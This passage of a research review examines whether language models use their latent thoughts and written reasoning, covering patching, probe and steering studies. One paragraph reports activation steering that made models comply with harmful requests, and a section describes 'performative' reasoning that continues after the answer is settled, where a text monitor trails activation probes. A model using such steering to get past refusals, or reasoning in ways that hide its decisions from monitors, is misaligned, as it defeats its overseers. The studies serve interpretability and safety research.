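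As in the chess study, a model that does worse after the removal may depend on the information in its latent thoughts, the extra computation at those positions, or just the usual format.

### Tracing the effect of the thoughts

A model that does equally well without its thoughts may still use them when they are there, since backup computation can replace them. To check, Aswal and colleagues used a form of activation patching called causal tracing. The donor run had the original question and the target run had another question with a different answer. They copied activations from the donor and measured the effect as

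$$\mathrm{IE} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{patched}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{unpatched}}}$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the output probabilities are from the donor's. As with the normalised effect, 1 is a full transfer and 0 is none. The table gives average divergences for GPT-2, so lower numbers mean more restoration.

| Model and task | No patch | Whole question patched | All thoughts patched |
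|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, graph problems | 15.3 | 1.6 | 14.2 |
| Coconut, arithmetic | 10.2 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Disturbed curriculum, arithmetic | 7.9 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| Pause model, arithmetic | 11.7 | 5.4 | 6.7 |
| CODI, arithmetic | 10.5 | 4.2 | 5.4 |

For Coconut on arithmetic, patching the thoughts had an effect of about $1 - 3.2/10.2 = 0.69$, which was larger than the effect of patching the whole question. The thoughts therefore carry information that affects the answer, but the test can't show whether that information is an intermediate result, the original numbers or the finished answer. On graph problems, almost all the influence came from the question.

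The single-position results suggest that recurrence matters on arithmetic. In Coconut, patching only the first thought reduced the divergence to 6.3, while patching only the sixth reduced it to 9.4. We would expect this gap if early thoughts pass information on to later ones. In the pause model, the choice of position made little difference (10.0 to 10.3). Because this control behaves differently, the single-position results are better evidence for recurrence than either of the decoded patterns.

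In the Llama version of Coconut, patching all the thoughts had little effect on arithmetic, although removing them cut accuracy by 21 points. That model may depend on the thought positions without getting much question-specific information from them.

### The directions that matter most

Aswal and colleagues also looked for the parts of a thought to which the output is most sensitive. For each thought position $t$, they computed how the model's error on each problem would respond to a small change in the thought. They then found a small set of perpendicular directions, the columns of a matrix $B_t$, that captured 95% of this sensitivity, measured by squared length. Finally, they changed the part of each thought along these directions:

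$$h_t' = h_t + (\alpha - 1)\,B_t B_t^\top h_t$$

$\alpha = 0$ erases this part, $\alpha = 1$ leaves it unchanged, and larger values amplify it. The control used the same number of random directions.

For Coconut on arithmetic, erasing about 127 sensitive dimensions out of 768 reduced accuracy from 35.7% to 9.2%, while erasing random directions reduced it only to 34.6%. The size of the edit doesn't explain the difference, because the sensitive dimensions held about 37% of a thought vector's length, and 127 random directions would typically hold about 41%. CODI's accuracy fell less, from 41.8% to 35.7%.

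On graph problems, erasing the sensitive directions had no effect on Coconut, but amplifying them at $\alpha = 100$ changed its answer 34.4% of the time, compared with 1.2% for random directions. Aswal and colleagues conclude that the use of thoughts is a matter of degree, and that even thoughts a model can do without have some influence on its answers.

The arithmetic results support this conclusion better than the graph results do. At $\alpha = 10$, only 0.2% of Coconut's answers to graph problems changed, and at $\alpha = 100$, the edit was more than twice as long as the original thought. The graph results therefore show that the later layers can respond to these directions, but not that they do so in a normal run. Aswal and colleagues acknowledge that such edits may create unnatural activations and that several explanations can fit the same intervention result.

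They also found that Coconut's thoughts barely changed from one step to the next on graph problems but changed a lot on arithmetic. The amount of change can be measured without an intervention, but it doesn't show which thoughts matter. The Llama version of Coconut had nearly static thoughts on arithmetic and still did much worse without them.

### Swapping thoughts between questions

In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) draw a much more negative conclusion. They trained four larger models on logic puzzles, with either five latent thoughts or written reasoning, and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They then replaced the latent thoughts or written reasoning for each question with those from another question chosen at random. The table gives accuracy before and after the swap, and the percentage of answers that changed.

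| Model | Latent thoughts | Answers changed | Written reasoning | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.9 → 61.0 | 17.9 | 62.8 → 43.4 | 52.8 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 39.7 → 40.6 | 7.8 | 75.2 → 25.3 | 73.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.3 → 69.9 | 11.4 | 75.2 → 37.3 | 62.3 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 74.4 → 71.0 | 23.1 | 70.5 → 23.7 | 74.9 |

Zhang and colleagues describe latent thoughts as placeholders and Coconut as "pseudo-reasoning". The MMLU results suggest that the models made little use of the contents of their thoughts, but they don't show that latent thoughts never contribute to reasoning. Many exam questions test knowledge that a model can retrieve while reading the question, and the models had learned to use latent thoughts on a different kind of problem. The arithmetic results show that Coconut's training method can produce thoughts that matter, even though a model may not need them for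 Coconut's graph problems.

Even on MMLU, the thoughts probably had some influence. LLaMA 3 8B changed 17.9% of its answers after the swap, and its accuracy stayed the same because about as many answers became right as became wrong. The comparison with written reasoning is also uneven, because a written explanation often names an answer that the model can copy and usually occupies many more than five positions.

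In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues pushed activations along a probe's direction to make models comply with harmful requests. In LLaMA 3 8B, this worked 50% of the time when applied to the written reasoning and 5% of the time when applied to the latent thoughts, but in Qwen 2.5 7B the difference was small (11.9% and 9.6%). The experiment provides little evidence about whether latent thoughts contain the intermediate steps of a logic or arithmetic problem, because whether a request is harmful isn't such a step.

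### Uneven influence and steerable thoughts

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, found that some latent thoughts affect a model's answer more than others. They set one of six thoughts to zero, let the model recompute the later ones and counted how often its answer changed. On arithmetic, several Coconut and CODI models changed 10 to 20% or more of their answers, depending on which thought was set to zero. On commonsense questions, the figure was mostly below 10%. In several models, the middle thoughts had the largest effect. Coconut was generally more sensitive than CODI, and larger base models were less sensitive than smaller ones.

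Replacing a latent thought with zeros can itself disrupt a model, as it did in the chess model. Li and colleagues therefore compared six replacements, including averages and noise, in one CODI model. The same steps tended to matter most across replacements, although weaker replacements changed fewer answers. The finding that some steps matter more than others is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

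They also measured how changing one step affected the answer probabilities at each later step. In written reasoning, a change mostly affected the next step. In latent reasoning, the largest effect often came several steps later, and in Coconut it often came at the final step. This is evidence against a simple chain in which each thought only contributes to the next.

Their evidence on parallel search depends on how they measured it. They chose yes-or-no questions that a model answered both ways when sampled repeatedly. When they scored the two answers directly, one was already well ahead after the first steps, but they found support for both with a probe on the thoughts until the last step. An alternative may therefore remain readable from the thoughts after it has stopped affecting the answer.

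Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, argue that early thoughts are "causal hubs" through which researchers can steer a model. They compared several interventions:

| Intervention | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Remove all thoughts | 10.7% |
| Keep only the first thought | 8.7% |
| Turn an early thought towards one that supports the answer | 21.5% |
| Move an early thought in the direction that most favours the correct answer | 24.1% |
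| Replace all thoughts with those from another question | 2.5% |
| Replace written reasoning with that from another question | 95.0% |

The targeted edits changed more than twice as many answers as removing every thought did. This is possible because the edits add information about the correct answer that the thoughts may not have contained. The edits show that the model responds to an early thought, but not that it normally stores part of its reasoning there. Removing thoughts tests that better, and keeping just the first thought prevented only about a fifth of the changes that removing them all caused.

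Chang and colleagues interpret swapping thoughts between questions as transferring a reasoning plan, because the output sometimes shifted towards the other question's answer. But only 2.5% of answers changed, which is weak evidence for a plan. This is closer to Zhang and colleagues' result, and suggests that most of what the model needs from its thoughts is the same for different questions.

Steering improved accuracy by only 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points on models with up to 8 billion parameters. For example, Coconut's accuracy on GSM8K with Qwen3-8B rose from 50.4% to 52.2%. Accuracy improved on every test, so chance is unlikely to explain all of the gains, but most of the models' errors remained.

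### Why the studies disagree

The task explains part of the disagreement. Cywinski, Aswal, Li and their colleagues found that latent thoughts had clear effects on arithmetic and much smaller effects on commonsense questions, graph problems and exam questions. A model may be able to answer the other tasks from what it works out while reading the question. But Aswal and colleagues trained a separate model for each task, so some of the difference could come from training. A single model trained on both kinds of task would allow a better comparison.

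Training also affects which thoughts matter and how easily researchers can read them. CODI models learn to match written reasoning, which may be why their thoughts often contain recognisable numbers. Cywinski and colleagues expect models trained by reinforcement learning alone, without written examples, to be harder to interpret. The disturbed curriculum made one GPT-2 model better at arithmetic without its thoughts, even though it had the same architecture as Coconut.

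The results for that model also depend heavily on the intervention. Removing its thoughts raised accuracy from 30.8% to 39.1%, but leaving them in place and erasing their most sensitive directions lowered it to 9.9%. The thoughts strongly affected the answer when they were present, but the model solved the problems better without them. A researcher who ran only the removal test could have concluded that the thoughts were useless, and one who ran only the erasure test could have concluded that they were essential.

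The most informative next step would be to repeat Cywinski and colleagues' replacement of intermediate values in both Coconut and the pause model. If changing a stored 16 to 20 produced the expected answer equally often in both, both models would be using the value, but recurrence would not explain it. If the change worked only in Coconut, researchers could then block the thoughts' access to results the model had already computed at the question's tokens. If the value still appeared in the thoughts and affected the answer, that would be much better evidence that the model had computed it there.

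## Applying the tests to written chains of thought

A model that writes out its reasoning can pass a value to later positions in two ways. Suppose it writes "Mozart died at 35" before adding 93. Later positions can use what the layers computed at "35", but they can also use the word itself, which is the input to the first layer at that position. To find the word at which a model determines its answer, a researcher has to separate what the model computed at a position from the information the written word supplied there.

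### Reading the final answer early

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tried to predict the final answers of two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, from the reasoning written so far. The questions had four options, and the target was the option the model eventually chose, right or wrong. They compared three methods:

- An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token so far, combines the activations accordingly and predicts the answer from the result.
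- In forced answering, the researchers cut the reasoning short and make the model choose an option.
- A text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads only the words and names an option if the model seems to have settled on one.

On MMLU-Redux, a checked version of the MMLU exam, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started with much lower accuracy and improved more gradually. The table shows the difference in how fast the monitor and the probe gained accuracy during the reasoning. A figure near zero means they improved at about the same rate.

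| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model keeps deliberating in writing after its answer can already be read with high confidence. When asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 went through all four options three times, although the probe assigned one of them over 90% confidence from the first step. The researchers conclude that reasoning is mostly performative on easy questions and genuine on hard ones. This conclusion fits DeepSeek-R1 better than GPT-OSS, whose figure for hard questions is still more than half its figure for easy ones.

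The early signal is strong enough that stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe's confidence reached 95% cut token use on MMLU-Redux by 68% while keeping 97% of the accuracy. But the results don't identify a word at which the model settled on its answer. Linear probes on single tokens performed near chance, and the attention probe combines many positions, so its success can't be attributed to any one of them. With forced answering, the model may work out the answer only when the researchers ask for it. Most MMLU questions also test recall, and a model can often answer those without any written reasoning.

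An answer that can be read from the activations early may later change. On a question about Python, the probe was about 90% confident in an answer that would have been right for Python 2. At step 38, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning turned to how Python 3 differs, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed. None of the three methods alters the activations, so the results support a presence claim for the reasoning so far, but they don't show that the model relied on the early answer.

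### The candidate about to be named

Written reasoning often mentions several candidate answers before it reaches a conclusion. Han and colleagues object that a probe for the final answer may only be detecting the candidate the model is about to name.

They used logic puzzles with several candidate answers and selected 353 correct solutions in which Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate before it first named the right one. From each solution, they took the vector at the token just before the wrong candidate. They then trained two probes of the same kind on these vectors, one to predict the next candidate named, $M$, and the other to predict the final answer, $F$.

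The two targets need different baselines. With $K$ candidates, guessing finds $F$ with probability $1/K$. But $M$ is always a wrong candidate here, so a probe that had only learned to avoid the right answer would find $M$ with probability $1/(K-1)$. Han and colleagues subtract each baseline, averaged over the puzzles, and compare what remains:

$$\Delta = (0.966 - 0.234) - (0.221 - 0.186) \approx 0.70$$

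Nearly all the signal was therefore for the next candidate. The table adds a second model and a public set of logical deduction problems, with baselines in brackets. On the deduction problems, some positions come after the model has named the right answer.

| Model and task | Next candidate | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, puzzles | 0.966 (0.234) | 0.221 (0.186) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, puzzles | 0.867 (0.244) | 0.240 (0.192) |
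| Qwen3.5-4B, deduction | 0.705 (0.211) | 0.166 (0.173) |

These probes read the last layer, but the pattern also appears at layer 20 of 32, where the two probes for Qwen3.5-4B on the puzzles scored 0.906 and 0.212.

The final answer became readable when the model was about to write it. The probe scored 0.182 sixteen tokens before the answer's first mention in the conclusion, 0.393 four tokens before, 0.857 one token before, and 0.389 two tokens after. A settled decision shouldn't become harder to read once the model has written it, so the high score was probably due mostly to the coming word. Planted-signal checks suggest that any earlier signal for the final answer was weak, at least in the direction they tested.

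These results don't contradict those of Boppana and colleagues, because the tasks are very different. Llama-3.1-8B did no better than guessing on the puzzles when it had to answer directly, so there may have been no early answer to find.

Han and colleagues also found a case where the final answer was easier to read than the next candidate. They ran Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions with its thinking mode on and used an attention probe over all the preceding text. They tested every position where the next option letter came within 64 tokens and differed from the final answer. At layer 22, the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 63 percentage points, and the probe for the next letter beat its own by 23. Before the model had referred to any option by letter, the final-answer probe still had a 40-point advantage. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, this probe gave the model's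 answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12% of the time, so the probe wasn't solving the questions itself.

An imminent mention can't explain those results, but the comparison between the two targets is uneven because the final answer stays the same throughout a response while the next letter keeps changing. The model, task, positions and probe all differ from those in the puzzle experiment, so it isn't clear which of them reversed the order. In an exploratory run on MMLU, the final answer also came out ahead at layer 19 of Qwen3.5-4B, which suggests that the choice of model doesn't fully explain the reversal.

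### A steering test that failed its own check

To test whether the model uses the information the probe reads, Han and colleagues moved vectors at layer 20 of Qwen3.5-4B in the direction that most shifted the probe's output toward another candidate. They had planned in advance to check the method where the model writes its final answer. A working edit should have changed the answer there, but this one did so in none of 400 cases. It did have some effect elsewhere, changing the next token in 20 of 400 cases just before wrong candidates. They rightly called the test uninterpretable, because an edit that can't change the answer even where the model writes it can't show that the answer is independent of an earlier position.

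They then replaced the whole vector just before the model named candidate B with the vector from just before it named candidate C elsewhere in the same solution. The model named C next in 70.0% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement vector came from a random position. The final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a replacement.

The swap supports a use claim for the next word, though Han and colleagues acknowledge that this result is nearly inevitable just before a name. The swap had little effect on the final answer, which is consistent with the idea that naming a candidate is different from choosing it. But the rest of the reasoning was left intact, so the model could have recovered the answer from there.

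### Moving reasoning states into a direct answer

In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) patched activations from written reasoning into runs without it. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B each GSM8K arithmetic problem twice, asking once for step-by-step reasoning and once for only the answer. Llama got 84.6% right with reasoning and 8.7% without. They then copied the vector at a single reasoning token into the last position of the answer-only prompt, at the same layer, and let the model continue.

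At least one such patch led Llama to the correct answer on 99.5% of the problems, even though its written reasoning had been wrong on about 15% of them. The 99.5% figure is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers tried many patches per problem. Patching a chain of 150 tokens at about half of Llama's 32 layers takes about 2,400 patches, any of which could produce the correct answer. Individual patches did so about 20 to 31% of the time, depending on the depth of the layer.

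The outputs show how the patches worked. Many made the model ignore its instructions and write out its working:

| What Llama wrote after the patch | Correct |
|---|---|
| Full reasoning in words | 62.5% |
| Mostly equations | 51.8% |
| One abbreviated step | 36.6% |
| Only an answer | 10.8% |

When the patched model gave only an answer, it was right hardly more often than without a patch. So in most successful cases, it seems to have solved the problem in the new text rather than getting the solution from the patched vector. One problem was to work out how long 720 grams of food will last three cats that each eat 60 grams twice a day. In its original reasoning, Llama left out the number of cats and answered 6 days. A patch from the word "need" in that reasoning made it start again, include all three cats and reach the correct answer of 2 days.

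The differences between tokens fit this explanation. In Llama, patches from verbs succeeded 41.8% of the time, while those from numbers used as inputs to a calculation succeeded 13.2% of the time. Patches from the first quarter of the reasoning succeeded more often than those from the last quarter (33.6% against 22.0%), although much less of the problem had been solved so early in the reasoning. Verbs and early tokens are natural places to continue an explanation, while numbers usually led straight to an answer.

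As a control, Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced the vectors behind successful patches with random ones of the same length. Only 20.7% of the patches still worked, so the content of the vector matters, but it may do little more than prompt the model to explain the solution. A better control would be a vector from the same kind of word in the reasoning about a different problem. If that vector worked equally well, the original's success would not be evidence that it contained anything specific to the solution.

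### Patching the problem and the reasoning

*LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) uses simpler problems, in which each value can be followed. In one, A = 1 + B and B = 2 + 3, and the model must find A. Worked examples in the prompt showed the model how to copy out B = 2 + 3, write B = 5, substitute 5 into the first equation and finish with A = 6.

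While Qwen2.5-7B read the problem, linear probes identified B at most 50.5% of the time and A at most 17.9% of the time. Their accuracy for both values passed 90% only during the written reasoning, a few tokens before the model wrote them. The model therefore probably had not finished solving the problem before it began to write, although a probe's failure can't prove this. The late rise in accuracy might also reflect the probes detecting the word the model was about to write.

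The patching experiment is better evidence. Kudo and colleagues replaced the vectors for one equation, four layers at a time, with vectors from another problem. They kept the written text fixed and let the model generate only the number being tested. Replacing vectors in the reasoning often made the model give the other problem's answer, but replacing them in the problem statement had little effect.

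For the final answer, this may show only that the model reads the numbers it has written. The equation A = 1 + 5 already contains the 5, so patching its vectors also replaces what that 5 supplied. The earlier step is better evidence of where the model computes. When the model was about to write the 5, patching the copy of B = 2 + 3 in its reasoning changed the number, while patching the same equation in the problem had almost no effect. The reasoning did not yet contain a 5 to copy, so the model had apparently read the 2 and the 3 from its own text and added them there. The patch covers a whole equation, so the addition could have happened anywhere from the 3 to the equals sign before the 5.

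The fixed text partly explains why patching the problem had so little effect. Once the reasoning contains a copy of B = 2 + 3, the model no longer needs the original, although it needed the original to make the copy. Some other model families showed a weak direct effect of the problem on B. The title's claim that models compute "faithfully" also depends on the task, since these models had examples to imitate and solved nearly every problem.

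### Steps that barely affect the answer

Much longer reasoning often contains steps that the model could do without. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured the effect of each step by slightly changing its numbers. After the step, they added the words "The final result is" and recorded the probability of the answer the model gave after its full reasoning. They did this with the earlier steps intact and again with the numbers in those steps altered too. Their score for a step is

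$$\mathrm{TTS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\,|P_{11} - P_{10}| + |P_{01} - P_{00}|\,\right)$$

$P$ is the probability of the answer. Its first subscript is 1 if the earlier steps are intact and 0 if they are altered. Its second subscript indicates the same for the step being tested.

Suppose a step checks an earlier calculation. When the earlier steps are intact, altering the check lowers the probability only from 0.95 to 0.94. When the earlier steps are altered, altering the check lowers it from 0.60 to 0.20. The score is the average of the two drops, $(0.01 + 0.40)/2 = 0.205$. A test that altered only the check would have measured just the first drop and missed the check's role as a backup.

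On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps and about 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's scored 0.005 or less. Zhao and colleagues call these steps decorative. Even steps in which a model checks its own work can have almost no effect. In an earlier version of the study, Zhao, Sun and colleagues reported that about 12% of a Qwen model's self-checking steps and 21% of a Nemotron model's scored below 0.005.

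The score can underestimate early steps, because it measures the answer immediately after each one. If a problem takes ten steps, the model may be unable to answer after the second, whether or not that step's numbers are correct. Every probability in the formula would then be close to zero, even if the rest of the solution depends on that step. This may partly explain why later steps scored higher on average. But it can't account for all the low scores. Nemotron kept most of its accuracy when the researchers removed the lowest-scoring half of its reasoning steps, but quickly lost accuracy when they removed the highest-scoring ones.

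Changing the text also changes everything the model computes from it. A high score therefore shows that the answer depends on the step's numbers, but not whether the useful computation happened while the model was writing the step or only at later positions that use it. The study's steering experiment tests the activations more directly. The researchers took the average difference between the activation vectors of high-scoring and low-scoring steps, then subtracted it at altered steps that had led the model to a wrong answer. This restored the right answer far more often than random vectors did. The difference vector seems to influence how much the model relies on a written step, but the experiment doesn't show where the model does that step's calculation.

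### Planning a later word

A model might also settle on a word long before writing it. An early choice is easier to distinguish from the model being about to write the word, but the text so far may already make what comes later predictable. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, generated 2,000 stories with four models and used probes to predict what kinds of events would come next, such as a change in a relationship. The probes beat the base rates for at least four events ahead, but they beat both of the main text-only predictors only for the next event. Success further ahead could therefore reflect what any reader might guess from the text.

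Rhyming couplets give researchers something more specific to test for. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line ending in "grab it", and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing them and adding a feature for another word changed the ending, but only when the researchers intervened at the line break.

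Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that a model is planning only if its internal representation of a future word meets two conditions. The representation must cause the model to produce that word, and it must also cause the model to write text that leads up to it. After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and removing this representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the next word would be "is" in any case, so this example meets only the first condition. Wu and colleagues' pre-caching, in which a model prepares information for later tokens, doesn't have to meet the second condition either.

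The simplest test of both conditions uses "a" and "an". A model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" should write "an" because "accountant" comes next. Of the five Qwen3 models examined in detail, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest consistently wrote "an" when needed. Removing the features for the planned noun made the models that had written "an" less likely to do so, and amplifying them helped models that had failed. Freezing all the other features made these effects much weaker, so the noun's features must act largely through other features instead of directly favouring "an". This is good evidence of planning, though only one word ahead.

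On couplets, the same models met only the first condition. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and amplified those for a different rhyme. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. To test the second condition, they removed the last word of each new line and compared the rest with the line the model had written without the edit. With the edit still in place, the model was about equally likely to produce the new rhyme after either beginning, so the edited line did not prepare for it any better. Near the end of the second line, the models seemed to retrieve the rhyme from the first. They had stored a sound at the end of the first line for later use but had not planned the second line around it.

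*Where's the Plan?* reports that even the use of this stored rhyme varies between models. In the largest models of the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, a probe at the line break could predict the rhyming word much better than a probe at the next position. The study then patched every layer at one position from a prompt with a different rhyme and counted how often the second line took on that rhyme:

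| Model | Last word of the first line | Line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B made much use of the rhyme at the line break. When the study patched one layer at a time, the last word of the line stopped having much effect around layer 30, and the line break then had the larger effect. That effect peaked at 63% at layer 33. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 48 to 78%, because the test used only five pairs of prompts.

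Path patching showed that five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carried most of the rhyme information from the first line's last word to the line break. Three of them gave at least 95% of their attention to that word. Changing only what these heads passed to the line break produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, while replacing the MLP outputs there never did. Gemma-3-27B therefore uses the line break, but probably to store a rhyme passed from the word before it. The study counted only the rhymes at the end of the second line. Testing whether the line's earlier words also change to suit the new ending would show whether Gemma meets Hanna and Ameisen's second condition.
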